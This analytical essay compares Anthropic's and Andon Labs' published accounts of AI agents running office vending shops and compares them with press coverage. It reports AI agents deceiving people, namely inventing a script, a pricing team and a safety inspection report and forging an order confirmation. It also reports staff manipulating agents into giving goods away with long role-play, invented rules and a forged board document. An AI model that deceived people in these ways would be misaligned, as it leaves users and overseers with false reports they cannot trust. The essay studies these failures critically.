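The best defence of Anthropic is that it published the material its critics use. Otherwise, nobody outside the companies would have known about the Irn-Bru offer, the invented payment account or the blazer. Anthropic also published a chart of the losses and admitted that the agent "did not reliably learn from these mistakes". PC Gamer's *Anthropic tasked an AI with running a vending machine in its offices* calls the post "surprisingly open".

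Anthropic did not present every failure as fixable, and its report included things that would be odd in an advertisement. It offered no explanation or remedy for the identity episode. It warned that if many businesses ran on similar models, they might all go wrong at once for the same reasons, and that criminals could use a money-making agent to finance themselves.

Some of the optimism has also held up. In June, Anthropic said a customer database, better search and stronger prompts would probably help. The companies added all three, and the shop did better, although other changes may have been the reason. By April 2026 an agent was managing human employees at Andon Labs' San Francisco store. "Plausibly on the horizon" was therefore a reasonable forecast that such jobs would soon exist, though the store doesn't show that an agent manages people as well or as cheaply as a person would.

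Anthropic's framing is most open to criticism for what it emphasizes. Its two main explanations, missing tools and excessive helpfulness, are both comfortable ones for a company that sells models. Customers or contractors can supply missing tools, and excessive helpfulness is one of the most forgivable faults an assistant can have. The same facts would also support a less comfortable description, that the agent had one goal and repeatedly gave it up when customers pressed it. Anthropic reports the lapses but doesn't ask whether an agent that drops its goal under mild social pressure would be safe with a more important one.

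Anthropic uses the word "deceptive" once in the June post, to describe the experimental set-up rather than the agent. When the agent invents a payment account or a meeting with security, Anthropic writes that it "hallucinated". That is probably the right word for both episodes, since nothing shows that the agent meant to mislead anyone. However, readers can judge Anthropic's choice of words only for the incidents it published.

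The forecast also suited Anthropic's public position. Amodei's warning about jobs was controversial that same week. Albergotti reports that OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said his company had seen no evidence of wholesale replacement of entry-level workers. Presenting the failed shop as a near miss fitted Amodei's side of that argument better than reporting only the failure. Anthropic therefore had an interest in the reading it chose, though people there may well have believed the forecast for the reasons they gave.

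In December, Anthropic still blamed phase one on a lack of scaffolding and reassured readers that "the model itself was very intelligent", but its conclusion traced many of the remaining problems to training. It said the models had made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This diagnosis is more candid than June's, because Anthropic does the training itself and better tools had not fixed the problem. But the description is still generous, given that staff had persuaded the agent to act against its own business.

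Anthropic's overall claim in December was also better supported, because the results had improved. It wrote that such agents were "on the cusp" of running a business, but that "we're not there yet" and the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" remained wide. It also counted the staff's tricks as useful "red teaming", meaning deliberate attempts to find weaknesses before someone with worse motives does. That is fair for an experiment in an AI company, but it presents the agent's failures with customers as useful research, which an ordinary shopkeeper could not do.

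### What the press kept

Other writers' accounts of Anthropic's June post differ a good deal, which suggests that the company's framing did not control the coverage. If it had, those writers should have repeated both the near-success and the forecast.

In *Anthropic Let an AI Agent Run a Small Shop*, published on the technology site Futurism, Al-Sibai quoted "close to success" to reject it. To her, everything about the project seemed to show how bad AI is at managing things in the real world. The article leaves out the middle-manager forecast and mentions the planned improvements only in a closing remark. This corrects Anthropic's emphasis but goes too far, since one month with one model can't show how good AI in general is at management.

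The Decoder follows Anthropic's structure most closely. It lists strengths before weaknesses and reports that Anthropic "blames most of these failures on limited tools and lack of support", wording that attributes the explanation to Anthropic without endorsing it. The article leaves out the other half of that explanation, Claude's training to be helpful, so the model looks better than it does in Anthropic's own post. It drops the phrase "middle managers" from Anthropic's forecast and presents the forecast as a promise that such agents could do real business tasks at lower cost. It also calls the project an "economic flop", which Anthropic never did.

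The programmer and blogger Simon Willison ignored both the near-success and the forecast. When he read about the set-up, he immediately wondered how gullible the agent would be and whether Anthropic's staff could be trusted not to trick it. "Evidently not!" he wrote, and quoted the passages on cubes and discounts. His summary is the most useful of the three for understanding why the results are hard to generalise, because it focuses on the customers. But he mistakenly wrote that people intercepted and reviewed the agent's emails before they reached the outside world. Anthropic had said that the tool couldn't send real emails.

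TIME, the outlet with early access, gave the forecast the most prominence. Its article opens with the question of whether AI will take the reader's job, and quotes the middle-manager sentence in full. It also quotes Anthropic's remark that an AI need only compete with human performance at a lower cost, but without the words "in some cases", which end the sentence in the published post. TIME may have cut them, or Anthropic may have added them after sharing the text. Either way, the claim in TIME is broader than the one on Anthropic's website. TIME had also interviewed the staff, so it could report facts that Anthropic had left out of its text, such as the starting and final net worth and the number of cubes.

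In these few articles, Anthropic's choice of incidents had much more influence than its favourable wording. Futurism, The Decoder and Willison all worked from the June post, and none of them reported an incident that Anthropic had not published there. The wording had limited influence, since Futurism attacked it, Willison left it out, and The Decoder attributed it to the company. The articles are too few to show whether the rest of the coverage followed the same pattern.

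## What do the two companies' accounts leave out?

Readers can check Anthropic's choice of incidents against only one other company document, Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025). Andon Labs published it on 28 August 2025, sixteen weeks before Anthropic reported on phase two. The report covers six language models, more than 500 users, over $14,000 in sales and all seven vending machines the company was running. Andon Labs named none of its hosts, anonymised its examples and cut messages it considered irrelevant.

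A reader can't learn much about any one shop from those totals. If all seven machines had been running since mid-March, when Anthropic's chart of the first shop begins, each would have sold about $83 of goods a week on average. At least one machine, at xAI, arrived months later, so the true average was higher, but it can't be calculated because Andon Labs gives no installation dates. Andon Labs also doesn't break down the sales by machine or model. Its examples identify only three of the six models: Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download.

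### What Andon Labs reported in August

The most expensive mistake began when an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, even special orders. A customer who saw nothing he wanted asked to buy credit for later, and the agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. Another customer asked for a thousand of these. The agent at first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, but after he told it to do the maths properly, it agreed to sell him $50,000 of credit for that price. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. After $13 of other orders, he had $48,987 left in credit and had paid nothing.

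Andon Labs calls this a direct loss of $49,000, but it is a loss on paper, because the credit was a promise of future goods. The agent later cancelled orders it had taken during the promotion. Andon Labs doesn't say whether these included the credit, or what the episode cost in the end. The agent's own summary doesn't help, because in it the agent described the customer's $1,000 as a "major cash injection".

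During the same promotion, a customer asked whether a Tesla Cybertruck was on the menu. The agent priced the truck at $1 and added it to an order that already included three tungsten cubes. After someone questioned the finances, the agent estimated that the goods it had promised would cost $493,345, against $40 in revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance, and the cancellations followed. A customer had earlier persuaded the agent to put a "trust" score and a "business" score in every message, and Andon Labs thought the agent was pursuing these scores far more than profit.

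A customer who pretended to have $1 million asked another Claude agent to find new language-processing algorithms. In response, the agent drafted an email to MIT's computer science laboratory proposing a licensing deal on behalf of "Vendings and Stuff, a B2B services company". A human reviewer stopped the email.

The cases that Andon Labs classes as deception are different because the agents invented things and then defended them. A GPT-5 agent told Backlund that it used a script to fill a shopping cart on Amazon, but no such script existed. When he pressed it, the agent named the script and listed its inputs. After he threatened to replace it or shut it down, the agent offered to stop using the script but still didn't admit to making it up.

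An agent running on gpt-oss-20b told Petersson that a dedicated team set its prices. When he asked for names, the agent noted in its reasoning that it should not fabricate real names, but then gave him four. In another exchange, Petersson asked a gpt-oss-20b agent for its latest monthly safety inspection report, which didn't exist. The agent acknowledged in its reasoning that it had no file and couldn't send email. It still gave him a link and a summary saying that the wiring and fire suppression were in order, and told him it had emailed a copy. The false safety report is more serious than the invented pricing team because somebody might rely on it.

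A founder of Andon Labs asked the questions in all three cases. Although the cases are good evidence of what the agents would do under questioning, they reveal little about how often ordinary customers received false information.

Andon Labs also describes how agents worked themselves into a frenzy. In one deployment, two agents handled daily operations and a third acted as CEO. Customers wanted refunds, which Andon Labs' staff paid by hand, but by the CEO agent's estimate the staff hadn't replied for a little over 30 minutes. The agent filled its reasoning with all-caps text about a "nuclear" payment apocalypse and created many useless notes and tasks. Andon Labs takes this seriously because agents in such a state stop using their tools efficiently, and because exaggerated language could cause dangerous misunderstandings in higher-stakes jobs.

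### Which incidents Anthropic also reported

None of these incidents is in Anthropic's December post, although a few have close relatives there.

| Incident in Andon Labs' August report | Model | In Anthropic's December post? |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 of credit for $1,000 | Claude Sonnet 4 | No |
| Cybertruck for $1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | No |
| Email to MIT about algorithms | Claude Sonnet 4 | No |
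| Invented Amazon script | GPT-5 | No |
| Invented pricing team | gpt-oss-20b | No |
| Invented safety inspection | gpt-oss-20b | No |
| "Nuclear" messages about refunds | Claude Sonnet 4 | No, but it has other overwrought messages |
| Excited exchange about gym memberships | Claude Sonnet 4 | No, but a CEO message is similar in style |
| Customer posing as Andon Labs staff | Not stated | No |
| Customer appointed chairman of a board the agent had set up | Not stated | No, but a customer briefly became CEO |

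The two companies describe the overwrought messages very differently. Anthropic says Claudius and Seymour Cash would sometimes be "dreamily chatting all night", and quotes them congratulating each other on "eternal transcendence" after what Seymour Cash counted as 12 hours and 47 minutes. It tells this as a funny story and says firmer prompts eventually solved the problem, while Andon Labs lists the same kind of behaviour as a safety finding. Both descriptions are defensible, because such messages are funny in an office shop but would not be if the agents were handling a hospital's supplies.

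Anthropic also briefly mentions that staff tried to buy gold bars below the market price and persuaded Claudius to end every message with a particular emoji or sign-off. The second trick resembles the trust scores in Andon Labs' report. But Anthropic doesn't say whether such tricks changed how the agent did business, which is what interested Andon Labs.

Andon Labs' August report also omits the identity episode and the rigged vote, both of which the company's founders had described on The Cognitive Revolution twelve days earlier. Anthropic had already published the identity episode, so Andon Labs may have seen no point in repeating it. The vote was also hard to describe without identifying the host.

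A more serious gap concerns the CEO's instructions. Andon Labs writes that its only worrying sign related to power-seeking was the CEO's language, including the words "empire" and "nuclear". On the podcast, Backlund had said that the company prompted a CEO agent to build a "vending empire" and to be "like an evil, super efficient CEO". If this was the same CEO, "empire" came from its instructions and isn't evidence of the model's own tendencies. Anthropic also quotes Seymour Cash on building the empire without publishing its prompt. The instructions are a less likely explanation for "nuclear", because Backlund recalled on the same podcast that an agent in the simulation, which had no CEO, had threatened a supplier with a "thermonuclear" filing in the small claims court.

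### Did these things happen in Anthropic's shop?

Anthropic can only have left out an incident if it happened in Anthropic's own shop, and Andon Labs' anonymity makes that hard to establish. The business name is weak evidence of where an incident happened. Anthropic says that Claudius named its business "Vendings and Stuff", which is also the name in the draft email to MIT. But the gpt-oss-20b agent with the invented pricing team used the same name, and Anthropic mentions only Claude models in phase two. Andon Labs probably copied the name between deployments along with the rest of the set-up. In 2026, Petersson told Latent Space that most AI labs had a machine running "a Claudius instance", so the company does reuse the agent.

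The deployment with a CEO matches Anthropic's more closely. Anthropic also had three agents, if Clothius counts as one of the two that handled daily operations. Anthropic's CEO agent, Seymour Cash, ended a message with "Execute with discipline. Build the empire," and the CEO in Andon Labs' report ended one with "Execute with empire precision!" The other agent in that exchange was researching a partnership with Fitness SF, a chain of gyms in San Francisco, so the customers were probably in the city too. Anthropic was therefore probably the host, though Andon Labs could have given the same three agents to another company in San Francisco.

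The Happy Hour is more doubtful. When that agent got into trouble, it asked Andon Labs for strategic guidance and didn't mention a boss, whereas Claudius referred a question about a security guard's wages to its CEO. The Happy Hour agent may therefore have worked for another host, or for Anthropic before Seymour Cash arrived. The tungsten cubes in the Cybertruck order are only weak evidence of a link to Anthropic, since news of the cubes had spread widely by August. The MIT email is a slightly better candidate because its author signed as "Operations Agent", which is also Andon Labs' label for an agent in the deployment with a CEO.

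Anthropic therefore probably left out the "nuclear" messages and the gym exchange, and may have left out the credit, the Cybertruck and the MIT email. The three inventions almost certainly don't count as omissions by Anthropic, because they involved another developer's models. Andon Labs doesn't name the model or host in the case of the customer who posed as staff, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether Anthropic should have reported it.

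The anonymity could easily lead a reader to conclude that Claude agents don't deceive, because all three of the printed deception cases involve OpenAI's models, while the examples with Claude show bad judgement or wild language. Three cases are far too few to support that conclusion, especially when the founders' questions produced them. Andon Labs also left out a case that might have changed the pattern. Backlund had told The Cognitive Revolution about an agent, whose model he didn't name, that claimed to have placed an order when it hadn't. When the staff asked for the confirmation, the agent sent itself an email that looked like one and forwarded it to them.

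### "Nothing concerning"

In that same interview, released on 16 August, Petersson summarized the coming report by saying that the monitoring "finds nothing, it's nothing concerning". Twelve days later, Andon Labs wrote that it had seen "multiple cases of what more closely resembles intentional deception".

Timing may explain part of the difference. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b on 5 August and GPT-5 on 7 August, and the interview may have taken place before Andon Labs had much experience with either model. The agent that invented the safety inspection dated it 31 July and promised the next for 30 August, which means that exchange very probably happened in August too.

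Timing doesn't explain everything, because Backlund told the story of the forged confirmation a few minutes after Petersson's remark. The host said it sounded like deception. Backlund called it "somewhat concerning" but doubted that the agent had bad intentions. He added that the company had seen no clear power-seeking, no attempts to collect sensitive information and no refusals to be shut down. Andon Labs repeats most of this in the August report. The founders seem to have meant that they had found none of the behavior that worries safety researchers most. That is a reasonable finding, but Petersson's summary alone would have given listeners a much more favorable picture than the report his company published before the end of the month.

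### Do the dates reconcile the profits?

In August, Andon Labs reported that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" from its staff. Anthropic's December chart shows weekly losses largely disappearing.

The two statements can both be true because they cover different periods. If Andon Labs' summary includes Anthropic's shop, the improvement may have come between September and December. Sonnet 4.5, the later of the two models in phase two, came out only at the end of September. In Lichtenberg's article, Petersson recalls that the shop was thriving after six months, which is also consistent with this timing. But Anthropic doesn't date the change in its description of the chart, so this sequence is plausible but not established.

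The statements might be compatible even if the periods overlapped. Anthropic writes about weeks with a negative profit margin, and a shop that makes $5 on sales of $500 has a positive margin but no meaningful profit. The amounts were small in any case. Seymour Cash's target for a single quarter, $15,000, was about as much as all seven machines had sold by the time Andon Labs published its report.

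Dates don't show what the interventions contributed. To judge the later profits, a reader would need to know whether the agents were getting more or less help by then than in August. Anthropic says only that the help included stocking shelves and getting the agents out of trouble with customers. The CEO's extra refunds may even have made more work for staff, if they were still paying refunds by hand.

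### What neither company has published

Six kinds of information are missing from both accounts, and each would help answer a different question.

- **Full logs.** Anthropic quotes a handful of messages and Andon Labs prints eight edited examples. With the complete conversations, an outsider could check whether a customer had set up a mistake earlier, or whether a member of staff had already warned the agent.
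- **Accounts.** Anthropic published charts of net worth, profits and best-selling products, and Andon Labs published one sales total. Neither itemised the costs. The excerpt of the shop's prompt that Anthropic published mentions no rent. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that the benchmark ignores the cost of running the model. If the shop's books ignored it too, the all-night conversations cost the business nothing, although he complained to Latent Space that the agents were "just burning tokens", the units of text by which developers charge for their models.
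- **Counts of interventions.** "Regular intervention" could mean one reminder a week or twenty a day. Anthropic's figures for the CEO's refusals and approvals add up to more than 900 decisions, but it gives no such count for the people who supervised the agents.
- **Incident rates.** Andon Labs says that most deployments faced several attempts a day to trick the agent. At two a day, one deployment would see about 60 a month. The published successes could be a large share of these or a tiny one.
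- **The method of choosing anecdotes.** Anthropic writes that "many other such stories arose" and doesn't say why it picked the ones it told. Andon Labs doesn't explain its choice either.
- **Who paid whom.** Backlund described working with AI labs as his company's business model, but neither company says what Anthropic paid for the shop, whether the agent's fees to Andon Labs were real payments or just entries in a database, or who covered the losses.

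The closest thing to an incident rate is a remark Backlund made on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said Claude usually resisted tricks that took one or two messages, but always ended up believing a false story that someone built up over ten messages or more. This is useful to anyone planning to deploy an agent because it suggests which conversations to watch, but it is one founder's impression. Neither company included it in its written account or reported the numbers behind it.

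Petersson told Latent Space that after a run of the simulated benchmark, the Andon Labs team used to ask Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whether anything interesting had happened "that we can tweet about". That is a sensible way to find surprises, but it would miss dull failures, such as forty late deliveries in a row, which might matter more to a business. If the company searched the real shops' logs in the same way, its examples are the most entertaining failures, and the common ones could be quite different.

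### How supervision can turn a profit into a loss

The missing labour costs could change the experiment's result. Neither company has published the hours or the rates, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a shop sells $600 of goods in a week.

| Item | Amount | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $600 | $600 |
| Cost of the goods | −$420 | $180 |
| Restocking, 3 hours at $25 | −$75 | $105 |
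| Supervision, 5 hours at $40 | −$200 | −$95 |

A company that deducted only the cost of the goods would report a profit of $180, a margin of 30%. Deducting the cost of restocking as well would cut the profit to $105. If the shop also paid the people who read the agent's conversations, approve its purchases and remind it of its goal, it would lose $95. On these figures, the shop could afford about 2.6 hours of supervision a week, or roughly half an hour per working day.

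It is unclear at which line the real books stopped. The agent's hourly fee covered physical work, and neither company's account suggests that an agent ever paid for monitoring or for a reminder about its profit goal. If agents never paid for these, even the most complete books would have stopped at the $105 line.

The example may make the agent look worse than it is. Much of the supervision was research, which an ordinary business wouldn't need, and one person can watch several machines. If the same five hours covered seven shops, each shop's share of the cost would be about $29, and this one would have $76 of profit left. Without an agent, someone would have to be paid to choose the stock and answer customers. The fairest comparison would be the total hours of human work per $1,000 of sales, with and without an agent.

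Gaps in the accounts will become a bigger problem as the businesses grow. Lichtenberg reports that Andon Labs formally employs the two workers at its San Francisco store and guarantees their pay, whatever the agent decides. This protects the workers, but it also makes any profit figure for the store hard to interpret unless the company says whether the figure includes their wages.

### Why they might have left things out

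Privacy is a good reason not to publish the full logs, because employees wrote to the shop on their company's Slack, and colleagues might recognise someone from a joke or an unusual order even without the name. Publishing the number of blocked purchases would identify nobody, so privacy does not justify withholding it.

Limited space explains many of the missing anecdotes. Anthropic was writing for a general audience, and after the story about the tungsten cubes, another about an over-generous agent may have seemed redundant. But Anthropic also left out a count of interventions, which would have taken one line, while including the agents' thoughts on transcendence.

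Security concerns could justify leaving out tricks that still work. Anthropic says it added no new defences against jailbreaks in phase two, so a detailed list of tricks would have helped others get free goods. The risk was modest as long as a person had to approve purchases, and Andon Labs did describe a weakness in its own software after changing the software. Security is also no reason to withhold the cost of restocking.

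Anthropic's December post doesn't mention the August report, perhaps out of respect for Andon Labs' decision not to identify its hosts. A link would have told readers that some of the anonymous incidents probably came from Anthropic's office. The omission also suited Anthropic, because it made the post's readers less likely to come across the "nuclear" messages or the finding that no agent had made a meaningful profit.

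Self-interest is a weak explanation for which anecdotes the companies chose to report. Anthropic reported that its agents were ready to sign an illegal onion contract and offered a wage below the legal minimum. Andon Labs reported that the "nuclear" messages came after its own staff were slow to reply. Companies that wanted to hide embarrassing incidents would probably have left these out. Self-interest better explains the missing financial details, since both companies benefit if the agents look close to running a business and neither gains by publishing what the supervision cost.

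The omissions may also be due to neglect. Andon Labs is a small team that admits it misses things in its logs, and perhaps nobody recorded how long the supervision took. Neglect is a weaker explanation for the missing count of blocked purchases, because the agents asked for approval in writing and Andon Labs could probably still count the refusals from its old messages.

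## What is known about the machines at xAI and OpenAI?

xAI and OpenAI also have Andon Labs machines in their offices, but neither company appears to have published anything about them. For xAI, the public record is mainly a few minutes of one podcast. For OpenAI, it is little more than a sentence in a newsletter.

### The Grokbox

On 9 July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched its Grok 4 model in a livestream. Petersson appeared on it to present the results of Vending-Bench, the simulated business, where Grok 4 had come first, ahead of Claude Opus 4 and a human player. About two weeks later, Andon Labs installed a physical machine at xAI. (The company has a newer name, SpaceXAI, in Axios' *SpaceXAI and Gopuff help you shop for more stuff* (2026).)

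Part of that lead came from the extra simulated days in Grok 4's runs. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that Grok had also earned more per day early on before levelling off, but that the gap between the best models was probably smaller than it appeared in the table. In spring 2026, Petersson told Latent Space that Grok 4 had been "way worse than what a human would do", which is hard to reconcile with its ranking above a human in the table.

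The founders were more guarded about the physical machine. When the host of The Cognitive Revolution asked whether it had a name, as Claudius did, Backlund said he thought the name was visible in a photo someone had posted, so he guessed it was public. It was the Grokbox. He then said that they couldn't really say too much about the differences between the two offices, but he and Petersson described a few anyway:

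- Grok was very efficient and Claude a bit more emotional, much as in the simulation.
- Grok talked more like a salesman.
- Employees at both companies tried to jailbreak the agent, and their chats looked "pretty similar".
- Grok was harder to jailbreak.

Petersson suggested that customers might be adapting to the model. Because Grok was harder to fool, xAI's staff perhaps tried more sophisticated tricks, while Anthropic's staff treated the more emotional Claude as a pet or mascot. When the host asked whether he had a number to support the claim that Grok was harder to jailbreak, Petersson said it was only a qualitative impression.

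The impression was also an early one, since the Grokbox had been running for at most three and a half weeks when the interview came out, compared with about five months for the shop at Anthropic. The founders already knew from their simulation that Grok was efficient and Claude emotional, so they may have noticed the chats that fitted this pattern. Still, they had read conversations from both offices, which almost nobody else had, and they had no obvious reason to flatter Grok over Claude, whose developer had been their customer for longer.

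Andon Labs' August report doesn't name the Grokbox, but it covers every machine installed by then. Andon Labs wrote in it that all its agents were "very sycophantic". If that is literally true, Grok gave in to customers too, and "harder to jailbreak" means only harder than Claude.

None of the examples in that report features Grok. This isn't remarkable, because the report has few examples and they leave out other models too. Grok's newness is a poor explanation, since the report includes an example from GPT-5, which had been out for only three weeks.

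The podcast host had criticised xAI for launching Grok 4 without publishing a safety policy or the usual test results. He also asked whether the founders had seen anything reassuring about safety inside the company. Petersson said they had no insight into this, since they had only delivered a vending machine and seen the chats. He didn't think xAI had realised that Vending-Bench had anything to do with safety.

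### The machine at OpenAI

In spring 2026, Sources reported that Andon Labs had machines in the offices of OpenAI and xAI. It gave no installation date, model or sales figures for either company.

The OpenAI machine probably runs on an OpenAI model, but neither company appears to have confirmed this. When Petersson said that most AI labs have a machine running "a Claudius instance", he was evidently referring to the agent's design, not its model. The founders compared Grok with Claude in real offices, so at least one of these machines ran on a model other than Claude.

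OpenAI certainly had its machine by spring 2026, and there is weak evidence that it had it by late August 2025. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b were both running Andon Labs machines. The gpt-oss-20b machine was in a company's office, since Petersson told the agent that he was the only customer there who didn't work for the company. That company may have been OpenAI, an obvious place to try out its own newest models. But it could have been any of Andon Labs' clients, because anyone can download gpt-oss-20b and other businesses could buy access to GPT-5.

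OpenAI has been more vocal about Andon Labs' simulations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reposted the results for GPT-5.5 to mock Anthropic, Sources reports. In the benchmark's competitive version, Claude models lied to suppliers and fixed prices with rivals far more often than other leading models. Petersson called GPT-5.5 "basically clean" and said it won its round by charging less.

The published examples from real offices suggest the opposite, since all three deception cases in the August report involved OpenAI models. Several things could explain this. Petersson told Latent Space that older OpenAI models had some problems of this kind and that newer ones behaved much better. The founders also drew out those three cases with their own questions. Models may also behave differently in an office. A year of records from OpenAI's machine would help show which explanation is right, and would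 test GPT-5.5's honesty better than a simulation that the model might recognise as one.

It is unclear whether Google or Meta has a machine. Petersson referred to "most of the AI labs" without naming them, which could include either company. Employees of any of these companies may have posted about a machine on social media, as someone did with the Grokbox.

### Has anyone forbidden a report?

No public evidence shows that xAI or OpenAI has stopped Andon Labs from reporting. Backlund's "can't really say too much" could equally reflect a confidentiality agreement, ordinary discretion about a new customer, or the fact that he had only a few weeks of chats to go on. His care over the name suggests that he treated details of the machine as private until someone else made them public. But the founders then compared the two models on a public podcast, which they probably wouldn't have done under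 a complete ban.

There is much clearer evidence of a restriction on Andon Labs' test of Anthropic's Mythos model, which took place before the model's release. The Latent Space host said the founders had approval to repeat only what was in the system card, which Anthropic published with the model. Petersson didn't dispute this, and he later declined to comment when a question touched on Mythos. Yet Anthropic is also the developer that has published the most about its office shop. A developer may therefore be strict about one kind of result and relaxed about another, so it is risky to guess at xAI's or OpenAI's terms from their silence.

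The lack of published reports may have a mundane explanation. An early selling point of the machines was that they would get a developer's researchers to chat more with their own model, which doesn't require publishing anything. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team publishes findings about risky model behaviour, so a strange month in the office shop gave it useful material. If xAI saw the machine mainly as entertainment, it had little reason to write a report.

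### What outsiders can't compare

The difference in what is public about the three offices is very large:

| | Anthropic | xAI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine in place | By March 2025 | Around late July 2025 | By spring 2026; start unknown |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7, later 4.0 and 4.5 | Grok; version not stated | Not stated |
| Agent's instructions | Excerpt published | Not published | Not published |
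| Sales or profit | Charts | No separate figures | No separate figures |
| Incidents tied to the office | Many | None | None |
| Known report by the host | Two long posts | None | None |

The gaps make it harder to check Anthropic's suspicion that its own training made Claude too generous. If Grok gave away just as much stock under similar instructions, the cause would more likely be something common to all chatbots. The remark that "all our agents are very sycophantic" is slight evidence for this. If Grok gave away less, Anthropic's training would be the more likely explanation, and the word "salesman" is slight evidence for that.

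Readers can't compare the employees' behavior either. They know that Anthropic's staff ordered tungsten cubes and rigged an election, but not whether xAI's staff did anything similar. Petersson described one incident in detail on The Cognitive Revolution without saying which model or office was involved. An agent with about $1,600 tried to buy five items at around $500 each. When the payment failed, it bought three and was left with roughly $100. The host asked whether all models spent money like this, and Petersson replied that his team hadn't tested all the models in the real world.

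Most of Andon Labs' other public experiments also use Claude, so they don't make up for the missing information about the machines at xAI and OpenAI. Fortune's *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine for our Trip to Arizona* (2026) describes the company's technology for running restaurants, stores and radio stations as "powered by Claude". Public knowledge of agents in real businesses is therefore largely limited to one family of models.

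### Why full reports would still not settle it

Even if all three developers published everything, the models would be difficult to compare because each worked in a different office. If Grok lost less money at xAI than Claude did at Anthropic, the reason could be the model or its customers.

The customers alone could produce a large difference, because in Backlund's experience Claude falls for long tricks far more often than short ones. In an invented example, two identical agents fall for 10% of short tricks and 90% of long ones, and staff in each office make 100 attempts.

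| | Short tricks that work | Long tricks that work | Total successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 8 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 26 |
| Office B | 5 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 50 |

The agent in Office B would look almost twice as gullible, although the two agents are identical. If Petersson is right that xAI's staff tried more sophisticated tricks, a simple success rate would make Grok look weaker than it is. The rate is even harder to interpret because, on his theory, Grok itself caused the staff to try harder. A business choosing a model may want the figures to include that effect, because its own customers would adapt too. To measure how easily a model is fooled, someone would have to send every model the same messages, which would make the experiment more like a benchmark.

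An agent's instructions also affect its behavior. Petersson told Latent Space that Andon Labs had varied the instructions in its simulation. When models were told that their score depended only on ethics and not on money, they stopped lying and fixing prices. When they were told to be very aggressive and put profit first, they became aggressive, and intermediate wordings gave intermediate results. A shop where the agent reports to a ruthless "CEO" is therefore not comparable with one where it doesn't, and nobody has said whether the Grokbox had a "CEO". Giving every agent the same instructions wouldn't make the test entirely fair, because one of the founders pointed out that a prompt might suit one model better for reasons people don't understand.

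Tools are another difference. Comparing Anthropic's phase-two shop, which had a customer database, with a Grok agent that had none would partly measure the effect of the database.

Andon Labs also can't observe every model equally well. Petersson said that in the simulation the company detects lies mostly by reading a model's reasoning, where the model may plan the lie before telling it, but that they can't really read Grok's reasoning. If the same is true in offices, a Grok agent and a Claude agent could lie equally often and Andon Labs would catch the Claude agent more often. The company asks its office agents to write a summary of their reasoning, which should help, but it concedes that a more capable model could leave out its real motives.

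Results also depend on the exact version of a model. Novak (2026) reports in *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* that Claude Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well in Andon Labs' simulation, and that Opus 4.8 did worse after Anthropic removed training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Opus 5 then made more money than any other model Andon Labs had tested. A comparison of "Claude" with "Grok" would therefore mean little without version numbers and dates, and the founders have given neither for the Grokbox.

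Swapping the models between offices would largely separate the effect of the model from the effects of the staff and set-up. If Grok resisted tricks better than Claude at both Anthropic and xAI, the model would be the likely reason. If both models did better at xAI, the staff or set-up would be the more likely reason. But a developer may not want a rival's model reading its employees' Slack messages, so a neutral shop is more realistic. When the Latent Space hosts suggested running the same shop with different models, Petersson said Andon Labs was definitely planning to try it. The company would need to switch back and forth several times, because a single change from Claude to Grok could coincide with a new season or a new clerk.

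## How does the story change when someone else tells it?

Anthropic or Andon Labs reported most of the incidents described so far. Journalists have reported on the same kinds of agent under other conditions. The Wall Street Journal ran a vending machine in its own newsroom, a New Yorker writer got access to Anthropic, and reporters have visited the store and café that Andon Labs runs by itself. Their accounts can be compared only roughly with the companies' own, because the customers and models also differed.

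### A machine in a newsroom

In November 2025, Anthropic invited The Wall Street Journal's staff to be the first outsiders to try a newer version of the shop. Joanna Stern accepted and described the three-week trial in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima carries in full. The machine was a cabinet with a large fridge bolted to the side and a touch screen for payment. It had no locks or sensors, so Stern stocked it, logged what was inside and fixed a camera to the top. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the agent started with $1,000 and could make purchases of up to $80 on its own.

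The companies began with the phase-one set-up, a single agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent followed its rules while only a handful of people could write to it. Then the paper opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. Around the same time it approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away.

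After a week, the companies switched to the phase-two set-up, with Sonnet 4.5 and the CEO agent Seymour Cash. For a while the agents refused discounts and special orders. Long then showed Claudius a forged PDF stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the Journal's employees. She added fake minutes in which a board suspended the CEO's powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Seymour Cash, who accepted the news after the two discussed it, and everything was free again.

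Stern writes that the agent was more than $1,000 in the red by the end of the first stage. The final loss may have been smaller, because the newspaper returned the PlayStation, and Slashdot reported only "hundreds of dollars" in its headline. The console cost far more than the $80 limit, so either a person approved it or the limit didn't work. If a person approved it, the check that stopped the $5 MacBooks in another deployment failed here.

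Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that the agent may have lost track of its goals because its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, had filled up. This fits Long's first success, which took 140 messages. It explains the second less completely, since an agent with room left in its context window could still believe a forged document if it couldn't check who sat on the board. The companies could have tested this by restarting the agent and showing it the same PDF, but neither has reported doing so.

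Logan Graham of Anthropic also told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the public versions of Claude. This matters to anyone generalising from the shop, and it makes the public models look better. In its December post, Anthropic calls Claudius "a modified version of Claude" and says it added no new defences, but doesn't mention that some of the usual ones were missing.

### One paragraph on Anthropic's side

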